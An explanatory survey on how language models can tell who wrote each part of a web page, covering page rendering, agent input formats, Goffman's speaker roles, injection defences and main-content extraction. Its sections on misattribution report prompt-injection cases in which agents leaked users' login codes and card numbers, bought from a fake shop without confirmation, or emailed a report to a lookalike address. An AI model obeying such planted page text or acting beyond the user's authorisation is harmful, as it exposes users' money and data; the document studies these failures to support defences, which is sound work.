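# Teaching language models to tell who wrote each part of a web page

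## The parts of a web page and how a model reads them

A web page usually contains the words of several parties: the writer of the main text, people the writer quotes, the site's operator, other publications, advertisers, and readers who leave comments. People tell these parties apart mostly by layout and habit. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, now also read web pages to answer questions or carry out tasks such as shopping. They usually receive a page as one run of text or as a picture. Speaker attribution is the task of working out whose words each part of the page contains.

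A span is a continuous stretch of text that gets a single attribution. Its speaker is the person or organisation whose words it contains, though definitions differ once text has been quoted or edited. Its provenance is the record of who wrote it, who changed it and how it reached the page.

Take an invented page on a local news site, with eight spans:

1. The site's menu.
2. A notice that the article is a republication from the *Harbour Gazette*, with an edited headline.
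3. The reporter's sentence: "The bridge reopens on 12 May."
4. The words of an engineer, whom the reporter quotes in the article.
5. A sponsored paragraph in the same style as the article, which an advertiser's script inserted.
6. A comment by a reader called Dana, who quotes span 3 and disputes it.
7. A reply under Dana's comment: "I wrote this article, the date is 14 May."
8. The site's label "Top comment", next to Dana's comment.

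The site's operator is the first party here. Spans 1, 2 and 8 are its platform text, which is the words a site puts around its content. The advertiser is a third party. Spans 6 and 7 are user-generated content.

### How the page comes together

*Populating the page*, from MDN, a reference work for web developers, describes how a browser loads a page. The browser requests an address, and a server usually replies with an HTML file, which is text with tags that mark paragraphs, links and other elements. The browser parses the file into the Document Object Model, or DOM, a tree in which each element is placed under the element that encloses it. While parsing, it also fetches the images, style sheets and scripts that the file refers to, often from other companies' servers.

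Scripts are programs that run inside the page and can change the tree's structure, style or content, as MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)* explains. The finished page can therefore differ a good deal from the file the server sent. Suppose the news site's server sends everything except span 5, and in its place the HTML has a script tag with the address of the advertiser's code. The browser runs the code, which creates a new paragraph in the middle of the article. The tree then holds span 5 in the same way it holds span 3.

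The advertiser could have used a frame instead, an element that displays a separate document inside the page. Browsers track the origin of every document, roughly the site it came from, and a rule called the same-origin policy stops code from one origin reading or altering another origin's documents. An advertisement in a frame keeps the advertiser's origin, but when a script writes an advertisement into the main document, the browser attributes the text to the site itself, as Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says*. This is reasonable because a script runs with the powers of the site that loads it, and the browser has to control what that code may touch, regardless of who wrote a given paragraph. But it makes origin a poor guide to who wrote the text. Google's Chrome has an agent that hides frames whose origins are unrelated to the user's task, and according to Iqbal, content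 like span 5 passes that check. Such content is common. On 86% of the 1,270 pages in Iqbal's crawl, the browser attributed to the site at least one element that a third party had created or changed.

Dana typed a comment into a form, the site stored it, and the server later sent it in the same file as the menu and the article. Text from Dana, the reporter, the engineer and the site's operator all has the same origin, and even a perfect record of which script wrote each part of the page would not show which of them wrote what.

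The browser uses the DOM to produce the visible page and the accessibility tree. To draw the visible page, it combines the DOM with the style rules, drops the elements that those rules hide, works out where the rest should go and paints them as pixels. The accessibility tree is a simplified version of the page for screen readers and other assistive software.

### What survives in each form

Before a model reads a web page, the code around the model, which developers call the harness, converts the page into a form the model can take as input. That form determines which clues remain about who wrote each part.

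Raw HTML has the most clues, many of them invisible to a human visitor. WHATWG's *Sections*, a chapter of the HTML standard, describes how a blog can mark up comments as article elements nested inside the main article, and it specifies that author information on the outer article does not apply to the nested ones. On a page that follows this pattern, the reporter's byline does not apply to Dana's comment. Google recommends that sites put the value "ugc" on links in comments and "sponsored" on paid links, but a comment without a link has no such label. Class names, which developers give to elements mainly for styling, often help too. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), a defence for web agents, uses names like "review-card" along with headings such as "Reviews". All these clues depend on what the site's developers chose to include.

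HTML is long, though, which makes it slow and expensive to process. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, a 2026 paper on ways to shorten pages, describes some harnesses that score elements by relevance to the task and keep the best matches, and others that delete whole classes of element, such as script tags. Deleting script tags makes attribution harder on the example page, where the advertiser's address appears only in the script tag.

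Many harnesses run the scripts first and then write out the resulting DOM. This version contains span 5, and perhaps the tag of the script that inserted it, but nothing links the two. The DOM doesn't record which script created an element or which scripts changed it later, so Iqbal had to add code to the browser to find out.

The accessibility tree is much shorter than the HTML. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field that took more than 100 lines of HTML takes only a few lines in the tree. MDN's *Accessibility tree* lists four properties for each object: its name, its description, its role (such as button or list) and its state, such as whether a box is ticked. There is no property for the author. Class names and the values on links disappear, but nesting often remains, and a label that developers wrote for screen readers, such as "Customer reviews", becomes the element's name.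 Some harnesses also keep frame boundaries. Playwright, a browser automation tool, documents a format in *Snapshots* in which the reference number of an element inside a frame begins with a code for that frame. Many sites have incomplete accessibility markup, which *Building Browser Agents* gives as the reason designers combine the tree with screenshots.

Extra clues help only if the model can use them. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that on web tasks, stronger models, including GPT-5.1, succeeded more often with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models frequently did worse with HTML. The paper measured task success, not attribution, so it supports only the general point that a fuller version of the page helps stronger models and can hinder weaker ones.

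Extracted text keeps the least of the original page. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a tool that lets the company's Claude models open web pages, describes a result made up of one plain-text document with an address, a title and a retrieval time. The tool does not support pages that JavaScript builds in the browser, so text added by a script can be missing. The model gets the wording of the remaining text, the order of its passages and little else.

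A screenshot keeps colour, boxes, indentation and type size, which the other forms tend to lose. It leaves out elements that the style rules hide, though a model reading HTML may well receive them. It also shows only part of the page at a time, whereas the text forms can include the whole page. An agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll before it finds a button, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes. If the notice in span 2 is at the bottom of the article, an agent that never scrolls that far has no reason to think of the *Gazette*. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of web agents, prints one old Wikipedia home page in three forms. A single heading appears as nested tags with identifiers in the HTML, one line with the word "heading" in the accessibility tree, and large type in the screenshot.

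For the two most troublesome kinds of span on the example page, the forms compare as follows.

| Form | Span 5, the sponsored paragraph | Span 6, Dana's comment |
|---|---|---|
| HTML from the server | Absent; only the script's address appears | Nested element, class name, Dana's name |
| DOM after scripts have run | A paragraph of the article, unless the advertiser marked it | The same clues as in the server's HTML |
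| Accessibility tree | A paragraph of the article | Nesting and any label for screen readers; no class name |
| Extracted text | Absent if the tool runs no scripts; otherwise a paragraph like any other | Wording and position, and Dana's name if the tool keeps it |
| Screenshot | The article's typeface, plus any visible "Sponsored" label | Indentation, a box, Dana's name |

### Tokens and role tags

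Whichever form the harness uses, the model receives the page as tokens, which are small units of text or images. A text token is a word or a piece of a word. Anthropic estimates that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe everything a model takes in as one continuous stream, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's question, the earlier conversation, retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning.

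Developers divide the stream with role tags. OpenAI (2025) documents the tags for its gpt-oss models in its guide to the Harmony format. Each message starts with a special token, followed by a short header with the role, a token that marks the start of the content, the content, and a token that closes the message. When instructions conflict, the model should rank the five roles in this order: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output), tool.

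A web page arrives under the last of these roles. The model writes a request to its browsing tool, and the harness fetches the page and puts the entire output in a single message with the tool's name in the header. The menu, the engineer's words and Dana's words therefore all sit between the same two markers. OpenAI (2025), in its *Model Spec*, a public statement of how its models should behave, defines the role as the source of a message. The source of a tool message is the program that generated it, so all eight spans have the same source. A harness could send eight labelled messages instead of one, but it would first have to know where each span begins and who wrote it.

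### Obeying the wrong party, believing the wrong party

A model that misattributes part of a web page may obey someone who has no right to direct it, or it may believe or credit the wrong person.

The first harm is the familiar problem of prompt injection, in which text that a model reads gets it to follow instructions its user never gave. Iqbal describes an agent in this position as a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program that uses its own powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. An agent that reads a comment may be able to send an email or make a payment, which the comment alone cannot do. Iqbal cites cases in which text in Reddit posts and comments led deployed agents to leak their users' login codes and card numbers. The web's older protections do little to prevent this. Sites strip executable code out of comments before publishing them, but an injection in ordinary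 prose contains no code. The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it does not restrict a model that has already read every party's text in one stream.

Role tags are supposed to help. Under the *Model Spec*, tool output and quoted text have no authority by default. If models followed that rule strictly, none of the eight could give orders, so stopping the first harm would not require knowing who wrote each span. In practice models do not follow it strictly, partly because they tend to infer the source of a text from how it sounds, as Ye and colleagues found. There is also an exception to the rule when a user delegates authority to a page, for instance by asking an agent to follow the site's directions for signing up to traffic alerts. The agent should then follow the site's directions but not the advertiser's, and the tool tag does not distinguish them because it covers both.

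The tag doesn't prevent the second harm, even when the model respects it perfectly, because it carries no information about whom to believe. This harm can occur without any instruction on the page. Suppose a user asks when the bridge reopens, and the model has 12 May from the reporter and 14 May from someone who claims to be the reporter. The model might also answer that "Dana says the bridge reopens on 12 May", which credits Dana with the sentence Dana disputes. It might present the advertiser's paragraph as the *Gazette*'s reporting, blame the *Gazette* for a headline that the site rewrote, or read "Top comment" as a sign that the site vouches for what Dana wrote. Citations do not necessarily expose these errors. In Anthropic's tool, a citation gives the document's title and the position of the cited characters, so a quotation from span 7 would appear under the article's title.

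A model that misjudges who runs a site can also cost its user money. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet, an AI browser, to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved card details and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation.

Defences against the first harm often don't address the second, and some of their designers say so. Villa and Tan exclude fake reviews meant to sway an agent's choice of product because they consider these a moderation problem that predates web agents. Deleting all comments before the model reads the page would be a cruder solution. It would prevent Dana's misattributed quotation, but reporters sometimes correct their articles in the comments. If the reporter wrote span 7, deleting it would remove the only correct date on the page.

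## What counts as the speaker of a passage

Span 4 of the example page contains an engineer's words, but the reporter chose which of them to print, and the site put them on the screen. Any of the three could be the answer to "who said this?" The sociologist Erving Goffman dealt with the same problem in spoken conversation. His essay "Footing", which appears in *Forms of Talk* (Goffman, 1981), divides the speaker into three roles. The EMCA Wiki, a reference site on the study of conversation, defines them like this:

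- The animator is the person who is speaking.
- The author is the person who selected the words.
- The principal is the person whose ideas, beliefs or sentiments the words express.

One person usually fills all three roles, but a different person fills each one when a press secretary reads out a statement that a speech writer composed for a head of state, an example from Goodwin's *Participation* (2004). Goodwin describes the principal a little differently, as the party who is socially responsible for what is said. Goffman calls a person whom the speaker quotes a figure, much like a character in a story.

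Linguists have since asked how general these roles are. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* develops Stephen Levinson's suggestion that the roles should be grounded in particular, recurring speech activities. Web publishing also has recurring activities, and some of them don't fit the roles well.

Suppose a company sends out a press release with a quotation from its chief executive, and a news site prints it unchanged. The site is the animator, and the chief executive is the principal. The author is probably someone in the publicity department who can't be identified from the page. Identifying the author matters less than identifying the principal, because a model that credits the quotation to the site's own staff treats the company's praise of itself as independent reporting.

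When a site republishes an article from the *Gazette*, the site is the animator of sentences that the *Gazette*'s reporter wrote, and the reporter and the *Gazette* both stand behind them. The headline is an exception because someone at the site chose its words. If it overstates the article, the site is at fault, even though the reporter's name appears directly below the headline.

In a machine translation, a program selects every word, so it is the author by the wiki's definition. It holds no position of its own, so the reporter remains the principal as long as the translation is accurate. If the program translates "12 May" as "12 March", the reporter never took that position, and whoever ran the program is responsible for the error. That could be the site or the visitor's browser. If the browser translated the page, neither the site nor the reporter has seen the translated words.

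A platform-generated summary is harder still. A shop's software might condense 300 reviews into "Customers find the sizing small." The reviewers hold the belief, so they are the principal under the wiki's definition, but none of them wrote the sentence and some would disagree with it. Under Goodwin's definition, the principal is the shop, which chose to publish a claim about its reviews and can correct it. That seems the better answer here, though the words "customers find" do give the shop some distance from the claim, much as a television interviewer in an Open University example raises a sensitive point by crediting it to "press reports".

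### Four definitions from 2026

People who build defences for web agents need a rule they can apply to every element of a page. Four defences published in 2026 use four different rules. All four rules are meant to separate content that might carry an injection from content that probably doesn't, and none was designed to name the speaker of every passage.

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, ask whether the page's owner can vouch for the content, which is close to asking whether the owner is the principal. Official product descriptions pass this test. Reviews fail it, as does material the owner fetches from elsewhere, such as other sellers' listings. The test depends on the owner being honest. When a model does the labelling, its instructions are narrower than the test. It looks for third-party text or media that could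 contain an injection, and ignores scores and counts that the platform computes.

In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) count a region as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can cause it to display different content. They reject authorship as the test. In their system, SA-CUA, the time on a post is user-generated because the user chose when to post, but the word "created" before it is not, because posting makes the word appear but cannot change it.

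Seip and colleagues considered asking whether a piece of content has room for an injection, rather than whether a user can influence it, but found that this gives inconsistent answers. GitHub, for instance, limits reactions to eight emojis, while GitLab accepts custom ones. The question about influence always has an answer, but it also catches a lot of harmless content. Using only that question, they labelled 20,744 screen elements by hand and marked 8,515 as user-generated. Of those, 2,048 held only restricted values such as dates and prices.

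Prismata sorts content by the kind of party it comes from: the site's developer, users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external parties such as advertisers. In the survey of real pages behind the system, anything the labelling model did not flag counted as the developer's. Once Prismata identifies an element as a user's, it gives everything inside that element the same label. Villa and colleagues call the labelling "inherently heuristic" and do not treat even their human annotations as ground truth.

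INTACT, the defence that Iqbal proposes, records which party's script created or changed each element. A party is a registrable domain, the part of a web address that an owner registers, such as example.com. INTACT credits the site with whatever its own server and scripts deliver, and treats a change as untrusted if it cannot identify the script responsible. This is the only one of the four rules that identifies the speaker by name, but the name is a domain, and one organisation can use several. For example, the holiday rental site Vrbo keeps some of its own files at travel-assets.com, which INTACT counts as a third party.

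The table applies the four rules to the same cases. "Open issues" are the unresolved bug reports and requests that a code-hosting site counts for each project. Some entries come directly from the papers, including SA-CUA's answers on timestamps and issue counts. Others, including the whole row on the edited headline, are inferred from the definitions. The site's own server delivers everything except span 5.

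| Case | Untrusted Content Masking: can the owner vouch for it? | SA-CUA: can anyone else change it? | Prismata: what kind of party? | INTACT: which party delivered it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp on a comment | Probably yes | Yes | User, if it is inside the comment's element | The site |
| Number of open issues | Yes | Yes | Developer | The site |
| Marketplace seller's listing | No | Yes | Hosted party | The site |
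| Edited headline | Yes | No | Developer | The site |
| Span 5, the sponsored paragraph | No | Yes | External, if the markup gives a clue | The advertiser's domain |
| Span 6, Dana's comment | No | Yes | User | The site |
| Span 7, the reply | No | Yes | User | The site |

A person can influence a text without composing it. Anyone who opens an issue raises the issue count, but it would be strange to call that person the speaker of "41 open issues", because the platform's software counts the issues and prints the result. SA-CUA's rule is a cautious way to draw a security boundary, but a poor way to decide who the speaker is.

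The seller typed the marketplace listing into a form, but INTACT attributes it to the site because the site's server sent it out. INTACT would do the same if the site's own script fetched the listing from the seller's feed and displayed it. Iqbal acknowledges this gap and suggests tracking which scripts have received data from third parties, but has not implemented it. INTACT's attribution can also change even if the speaker stays the same. If the news site hired an outside company whose script displayed the site's comments, INTACT would attribute Dana's comment to that company.

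All four rules correctly attribute the edited headline to the site. They do less well on the article underneath it. If the site stores its own copy, SA-CUA, Prismata and INTACT would all normally attribute the article to the site, leaving out the reporter and the *Gazette*. Under Untrusted Content Masking, the speaker is unclear because the site's owner took the article from elsewhere but also chose to publish it.

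INTACT does best on span 5, the sponsored paragraph. The site cannot vouch for this paragraph, but under Untrusted Content Masking somebody has to notice and label it. Iqbal objects that owners often don't know what third-party scripts will load, and that Prismata will also attribute such a paragraph to the site if the markup doesn't indicate otherwise. INTACT observes the script directly. It also distinguishes creating an element from modifying one, which is useful because third-party scripts had modified the site's own elements on 836 of the 1,270 pages in Iqbal's crawl. Those modifications include changes to attributes and code as well as text, so many of them may have left the wording unchanged.

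Three of the rules correctly attribute spans 6 and 7 to a user, but they don't distinguish Dana from the writer of the reply, or Dana's own words from the reporter's sentence that Dana quotes. Prismata's inheritance rule can also cause the opposite error. If the site places its "Top comment" label inside the comment's element, the rule attributes that label to a user.

A further rule in SA-CUA shows why attribution and trust should be separate decisions. On a self-published page, the operator is also the author and nobody else can change the content, so all of it counts as operator-controlled under the definition. Seip and colleagues' system still treats the whole page as untrusted. That judgement about the author may well be sensible, but it doesn't establish who the author is.

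### The task

The input is a page, in whatever form the model receives it. The output is a set of spans. For each span *i*, the system returns

(*start*ᵢ, *end*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ), where *C*ᵢ = (*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₖ).

The first two values mark where the span begins and ends. *C*ᵢ is an ordered chain of speakers. It starts with the party that presents the words to the visitor, normally the site, and each later entry is a party whose words the previous party presents. The last entry, *a*ₖ, is the party whose words they are. Any entry can be "unknown". The confidence *p*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the whole chain is right.

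| Text | Chain |
|---|---|
| Span 3, the reporter's sentence | site, *Gazette*, reporter |
| Span 4, the engineer's words | site, *Gazette*, reporter, engineer |
| Span 5, the sponsored paragraph | site, advertiser |
| Span 6, the words Dana quotes | site, Dana, reporter |
| Span 6, Dana's own words | site, Dana |
| Span 7, the reply | site, unknown |
| Span 8, the label "Top comment" | site |

Span 6 has to be split in two because a span can have only one attribution. The chain for the quoted words leaves out the *Gazette* because Dana is quoting the reporter. The sentence's path from the newspaper to the comment belongs in its provenance.

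Where Goffman's author and principal differ, the chain ends with the principal. The chain for the quotation in the press release ends with the chief executive, whether or not a publicist drafted it. For an accurate translation, the chain still ends with the reporter, after an entry for whoever ran the translation program. The chain for the shop's summary ends with the shop, and the summary's provenance lists the reviews.

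### Why a quotation needs a chain

*Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story in which a woman called Ann quotes her husband, Don. Both are speakers of the quoted words, in different ways. Don composed them, while Ann utters them and takes a stance on what he did by saying them.

Dana does the same with the reporter's sentence, and a single name would leave out part of this. If the label is "Dana", a model may attribute to Dana the date that Dana disputes. If the label is "reporter", it omits the fact that the sentence came through a comment, and Dana could have misquoted it. Worse, any commenter could give invented words the reporter's credibility by putting them in quotation marks. The chain (site, Dana, reporter) means only that the site shows Dana presenting these words as the reporter's. The order matters because (site, reporter, Dana) would describe an article in which the reporter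 quotes Dana.

One link can be wrong even if the others are right. The site's records may leave little doubt that Dana's account posted the comment, even though nobody has yet compared the quotation's wording with span 3. Suppose a system is 99% sure of the link from the site to Dana and 90% sure of the link from Dana to the reporter. If the two errors are independent, its confidence in the whole chain is 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.89. Its confidence in a longer chain of equally reliable links would be lower.

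"Unknown" is also different from a default. If a system assigns every unexplained passage to the site, a reader of its output cannot distinguish a menu that the site certainly wrote from an advertisement with no clue to its origin. A model that receives span 5 as plain text, with no label and no record of the script, should return (site, unknown).

### Claimed and established identity

The writer of span 7 claims to be the reporter. The claim is worth keeping, but anyone could have typed it, so it goes in a separate field next to the chain, which still lists the speaker as unknown. That entry should change only on evidence the writer doesn't control, such as a staff badge that only the site can add or a match with an account that the *Gazette* lists as the reporter's.

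The name next to a comment, such as "Dana", identifies an account. The site's records may show that one account posted several comments without showing who owns it. Seip and colleagues built tests around this problem. In one, two accounts on a code-hosting site display the same name as the user's teammate, and the agent can tell which one is real only by checking their unique usernames against a trusted contact list.

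Capable models still make this mistake. Seip and colleagues also ran ten hard attack tasks on two of Anthropic's models, with the company's standard safeguards on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, but Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both times sending a sales report to someone whose email address resembled a colleague's.

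## Separating the article from the rest of the page

A system can only attribute the text it receives, and many harnesses often delete a large part of a page before passing it on. They find the main content, such as an article or a discussion thread, and remove everything else, including menus, footers, lists of links and advertisements. Researchers call this step main-content extraction or boilerplate removal. Search engines use it to index pages, and AI developers use it to prepare training text.

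The page-reading tool in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, removes menus, footers, sidebars, scripts and frames. It then removes every hyperlink, along with any "ugc" or "sponsored" values the site put on it. The model receives the rest as Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists. Other tools clean much less. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, describes a live fetch that returned about 13,000 characters, with navigation and interface text before the article.

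### Text and link density

The classic method needs very little information about a page. Kohlschütter, Fankhauser and Nejdl (2010), in *Boilerplate Detection using Shallow Text Features*, split the HTML into blocks at every tag except link tags. For each block they count the words and compute the link density, which is the share of the words that are inside links. A decision tree then labels the block from its own numbers and those of its two neighbours:

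- If more than a third of the block's words are in links, it is boilerplate.
- If the previous block consists mostly of links (over 56% of its words), the current block is content only if it has more than 40 words or the next block has more than 17.
- In all other cases, the block is content if it has more than 16 words, if the next block has more than 15, or if the previous block has more than 4.

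On 621 news pages from 408 sites, this tree reached an F1 score of 92%. F1 combines precision, the share of the extracted text that belongs to the article, with recall, the share of the article's text that the tool extracted. A classifier using all 67 features that Kohlschütter and colleagues tested reached only 95%.

The rules work because menus and buttons consist of short phrases, while explanations need full sentences. In a simple statistical model that Kohlschütter and colleagues fitted to the news pages, short blocks average 2.5 words and long ones 23. But user comments can also contain full sentences. On the news pages, they had much the same text density (words per line) as the articles, so this measure can separate articles from menus but not from comments.

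For news sites, Kohlschütter and colleagues added a filter that deletes everything below a heading such as "User comments:". The filter raised the average score on news pages from 91% to 96% but lowered it from 90% to 80% on a more varied set of pages.

### Labelling blocks in sequence

Later extractors chose the labels for all the blocks on a page together. Vogels, Ganea and Eickhoff (2018), in *Web2Text*, compute 128 features for each block, such as its average word length, and 25 for each pair of neighbours, such as their distance in the DOM. One neural network estimates the probability *p*ᵢ(*ℓ*ᵢ) that block *i* has the label *ℓ*ᵢ, which is either content or boilerplate. A second network estimates the probability of each combination of labels on two neighbouring blocks. Web2Text picks the labels that maximise

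∏ *p*ᵢ(*ℓ*ᵢ) × (∏ *p*ᵢ,ᵢ₊₁(*ℓ*ᵢ, *ℓ*ᵢ₊₁))^0.1

The small exponent limits the influence of the neighbours, but they can still decide a close case. Suppose the first network gives the sponsored paragraph in span 5 a 45% chance of being content, and the blocks on both sides are clearly content. If the second network gives a probability of 0.6 to a pair of content blocks and 0.1 to each mixed pair, "content" scores 0.45 × (0.6 × 0.6)^0.1, or about 0.41, and "boilerplate" scores 0.55 × (0.1 × 0.1)^0.1, or about 0.35. The advertisement is labelled content because it is in the middle of an article. In their own tests, Vogels and colleagues found that the pair probabilities improved the results only marginally.

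Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2020), in *Boilerplate Removal using a Neural Sequence Labeling Model*, dropped the hand-made features. Their system, BoilerNet, represents each block by its words and by how often each HTML tag occurs among the elements around it. A recurrent neural network processes the blocks forwards and backwards and labels each one. On 100 test pages from 2017 search results, BoilerNet scored 0.78 for content, compared with 0.68 for Web2Text.

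BoilerNet's input can include a clue to who wrote a piece of text. If the news site follows the HTML standard, Dana's comment is inside two article elements and the reporter's text is inside one. But BoilerNet has only two output labels, and it can give the comment and the article the same one.

### Language models as extractors

*An Empirical Comparison of Web Content Extraction Algorithms* (Bevendorff, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) found that deep neural extractors did rather poorly. The most robust tools included Readability and Trafilatura, which rely mainly on hand-written rules. Small language models have since changed this, at least on some tests.

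ReaderLM-v2, from the company Jina AI, reads HTML and writes out the main content as Markdown. Because it generates every word, it can produce words that are not on the page, and a system might then attribute them to a real person. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dripper*, avoid this risk with an extractor called MinerU-HTML, whose model only labels blocks:

1. The program deletes scripts, menus, headers, footers and sidebars, and all attributes except class names, identifiers and a few details of images.
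2. It splits the remainder into numbered blocks and shortens the long ones. The average page shrinks from 44,590 tokens to 6,960.
3. A model with 0.6 billion parameters labels each number "main" or "other". The program blocks any other output.
4. The program copies the "main" blocks from a fuller version of the page.

The wording therefore comes from the page itself. However, if a site puts the byline in a header element, the first step deletes it before the model receives any input.

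Two recent benchmarks compare these tools. Liu and colleagues built WebMainBench, and *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) tests 13 extractors on seven types of page. The table gives F1 scores. In its first row, GPT-5 replaces the small model in MinerU-HTML. The rs-trafilatura extractor is Foley's own tool.

| Extractor | WebMainBench, all pages | WebMainBench, conversations | WCXB, articles | WCXB, forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
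| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| MinerU-HTML | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| rs-trafilatura | not tested | not tested | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Trafilatura | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| ReaderLM-v2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

WebMainBench scores extractors by matching sequences of five tokens, while WCXB counts matching words in any order. So an extractor could move Dana's comment into the middle of the reporter's article without changing its F1 score on WCXB.

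Every tool whose results Foley broke down by page type did worse on forums than on articles. One reason is that some tools treat class names related to comments as a sign of boilerplate, so on a forum they delete the discussion itself. A model could have used the same class names to tell the posts apart.

### What the datasets count as content

Scores also depend on what the annotators counted as content, and datasets differ most over comments. CleanEval, a 2007 competition, used about 800 pages from search engines. Under its guidelines (Baroni and Sharoff, 2007, *CLEANEVAL*), annotators had to delete navigation, link lists, legal notices, advertisements and spam. They kept ordinary comments but had to delete long quotations of other posts from forum replies. The sample page has a commenter's name as a heading above the comment, but the format had no nesting, so it could not record which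 post a reply answered.

Seven annotators gave user comments a separate label in the 621 news pages. Kohlschütter and colleagues used this label only to measure how much of the text was comments, and then counted the comments as content.

Bevendorff and colleagues combined these two datasets with six others, 3,985 pages in all, and noted that "main content" has no clear-cut definition. Bournonville, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Evaluation of Main Content Extractors for Web Pages*, found that comments made up 48% of the reference text in Dragnet, one of the eight datasets. Extractors generally skip comments by default, so they lost marks for working as intended. When Bournonville and colleagues removed the comments from the reference text, Readability's score rose from 0.81 to 0.90.

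WebMainBench has 7,809 pages in 46 languages. Annotators clicked on the HTML elements that hold the main content, and two more people checked each page. Articles, comments and forum posts count as main content because people wrote them, but Liu and colleagues exclude usernames and timestamps as automatically generated metadata.

WCXB has 2,008 pages. Anthropic's Claude drafted and reviewed the reference text, and one person made the final decisions. The benchmark stores only one author name per page, which works for a news article but not for a forum thread. Foley also stripped advertising tags from the pages beforehand, so the benchmark is of little use for studying advertisements that a script places inside an article.

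None of these labels identifies who wrote a passage. "Content" means that the passage serves the page's purpose, so on a forum it can cover posts by ten different people. "Boilerplate" can include a notice that changes who is responsible for the text above it. On WebMainBench, extracting content conflicts directly with identifying authors, because an extractor can get a perfect score only if it deletes every username.

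### The example page after extraction

The decision tree of Kohlschütter and colleagues is simple enough to apply to the example page by hand. We assume that the scripts have run, the republication notice is just below the menu, and the reporter's byline and the two commenters' account names are links. We also assume word counts for the longer blocks.

| Block, in page order | Words | Share in links | Result |
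|---|---|---|---|
| Span 1, the menu | 6 | 100% | Deleted |
| Span 2, the republication notice | 13 | 15% | Deleted |
| The edited headline | 6 | 0% | Kept |
| The reporter's byline | 3 | 67% | Deleted |
| Spans 3 and 4, in one paragraph | 45 | 0% | Kept |
| Span 5, the sponsored paragraph | 35 | 11% | Kept |
| Span 8, "Top comment" | 2 | 0% | Kept |
| Dana's name | 1 | 100% | Deleted |
| Span 6, the sentence Dana quotes | 6 | 0% | Kept |
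| Span 6, Dana's own words | 20 | 0% | Kept |
| The account name on the reply | 1 | 100% | Deleted |
| Span 7, the reply | 9 | 0% | Deleted |

The notice disappears because it is short and comes between a block of links and a short headline. The headline stays, so the model receives the site's wording with no sign that the site changed it. The remaining text doesn't name the reporter or the *Gazette* unless the engineer's quotation mentions them.

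The advertisement now appears as an ordinary paragraph after the engineer's words. It is followed by the words "Top comment", a second copy of "The bridge reopens on 12 May." and Dana's objection, without Dana's name. A model could easily read the objection as the reporter's own correction. The extractor removed the reply with the date 14 May because it is short, follows a link and is the last block on the page. If the reporter did write that reply, the extractor has deleted the correct date and kept the wrong one twice.

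MinerU-HTML should do better on some of these blocks. Its training labels came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which Liu and colleagues instructed to exclude sponsored content inside articles and keep text that users wrote. If MinerU-HTML follows those labels, it will remove the advertisement and keep the reply. It will also remove author names, usernames and publication times, with exceptions such as the author of a book on a page about that book. Liu and colleagues also instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to mark doubtful blocks as "other", so MinerU-HTML could easily drop the republication notice. The resulting text would be cleaner, but it would contain three people's statements about the date with no names attached.

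Extraction can keep authors' names. *PACE* (2026) fits a separate extractor to each publisher's pages and collects metadata along with the article body. A forum would need a separate metadata record for every post.

### Text that visitors cannot see

Most extractors read a page's code without rendering the page, because rendering is slow, so they may keep text that no visitor sees. MinerU-HTML deletes an element if its code contains a style that hides it. But the hiding rule can also be in a separate style sheet, and Liu and colleagues point out that web archives usually store pages without those files. The extractor then has no direct way to tell that the text is hidden.

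Deleting all hidden text would go too far, because some of it is ordinary content from the site itself. A shop may put a product's specifications in a tab that opens only when clicked. Foley found that some product pages have their descriptions in JSON-LD, a block of structured data in the page's code, and that extractors lose content when they ignore it. Other hidden text could be left over from an old template or come from someone trying to influence a model. Once an extractor has merged hidden text with the article, the model cannot tell these cases apart.

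Comparing the extracted text with the page as a browser displays it would expose such passages. *ReScraper* (2026), a system for cleaning training text, makes this comparison in its evaluation. The language model that grades an extraction also receives the page's visible text, and it counts any extracted text missing from it as boilerplate unless that text clearly belongs to the main content. Neither WebMainBench nor WCXB scores hidden text separately, so their results do not show how often extractors keep it.

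### Training corpora

Developers have usually built open training corpora by running a single extractor over Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) list three examples in *Beyond a Single Extractor*: DCLM uses Resiliparse, FineWeb uses Trafilatura, and Nemotron-CC uses jusText. When they put the output of all three tools through the same quality filters, only 39% of the surviving pages passed with more than one tool. The choice of extractor thus affects which people's writing a model learns from and how much of that writing keeps its author's name. Performance also varies by language, and Bournonville and colleagues found that Trafilatura scored 0.88 on English news pages but 0.56 on Chinese ones.

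MinerU-HTML takes too much compute to run on every page of a large archive. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens built by grouping pages that share a template, running the model on one page from each group, and turning its decisions into rules for the others. This means running the model on about 0.4% of the 300 billion pages in Common Crawl. If the model discards the republication notice on one page of the news site, the rule can remove it from every republished article in the group, and a decision to keep bylines would apply just as widely.

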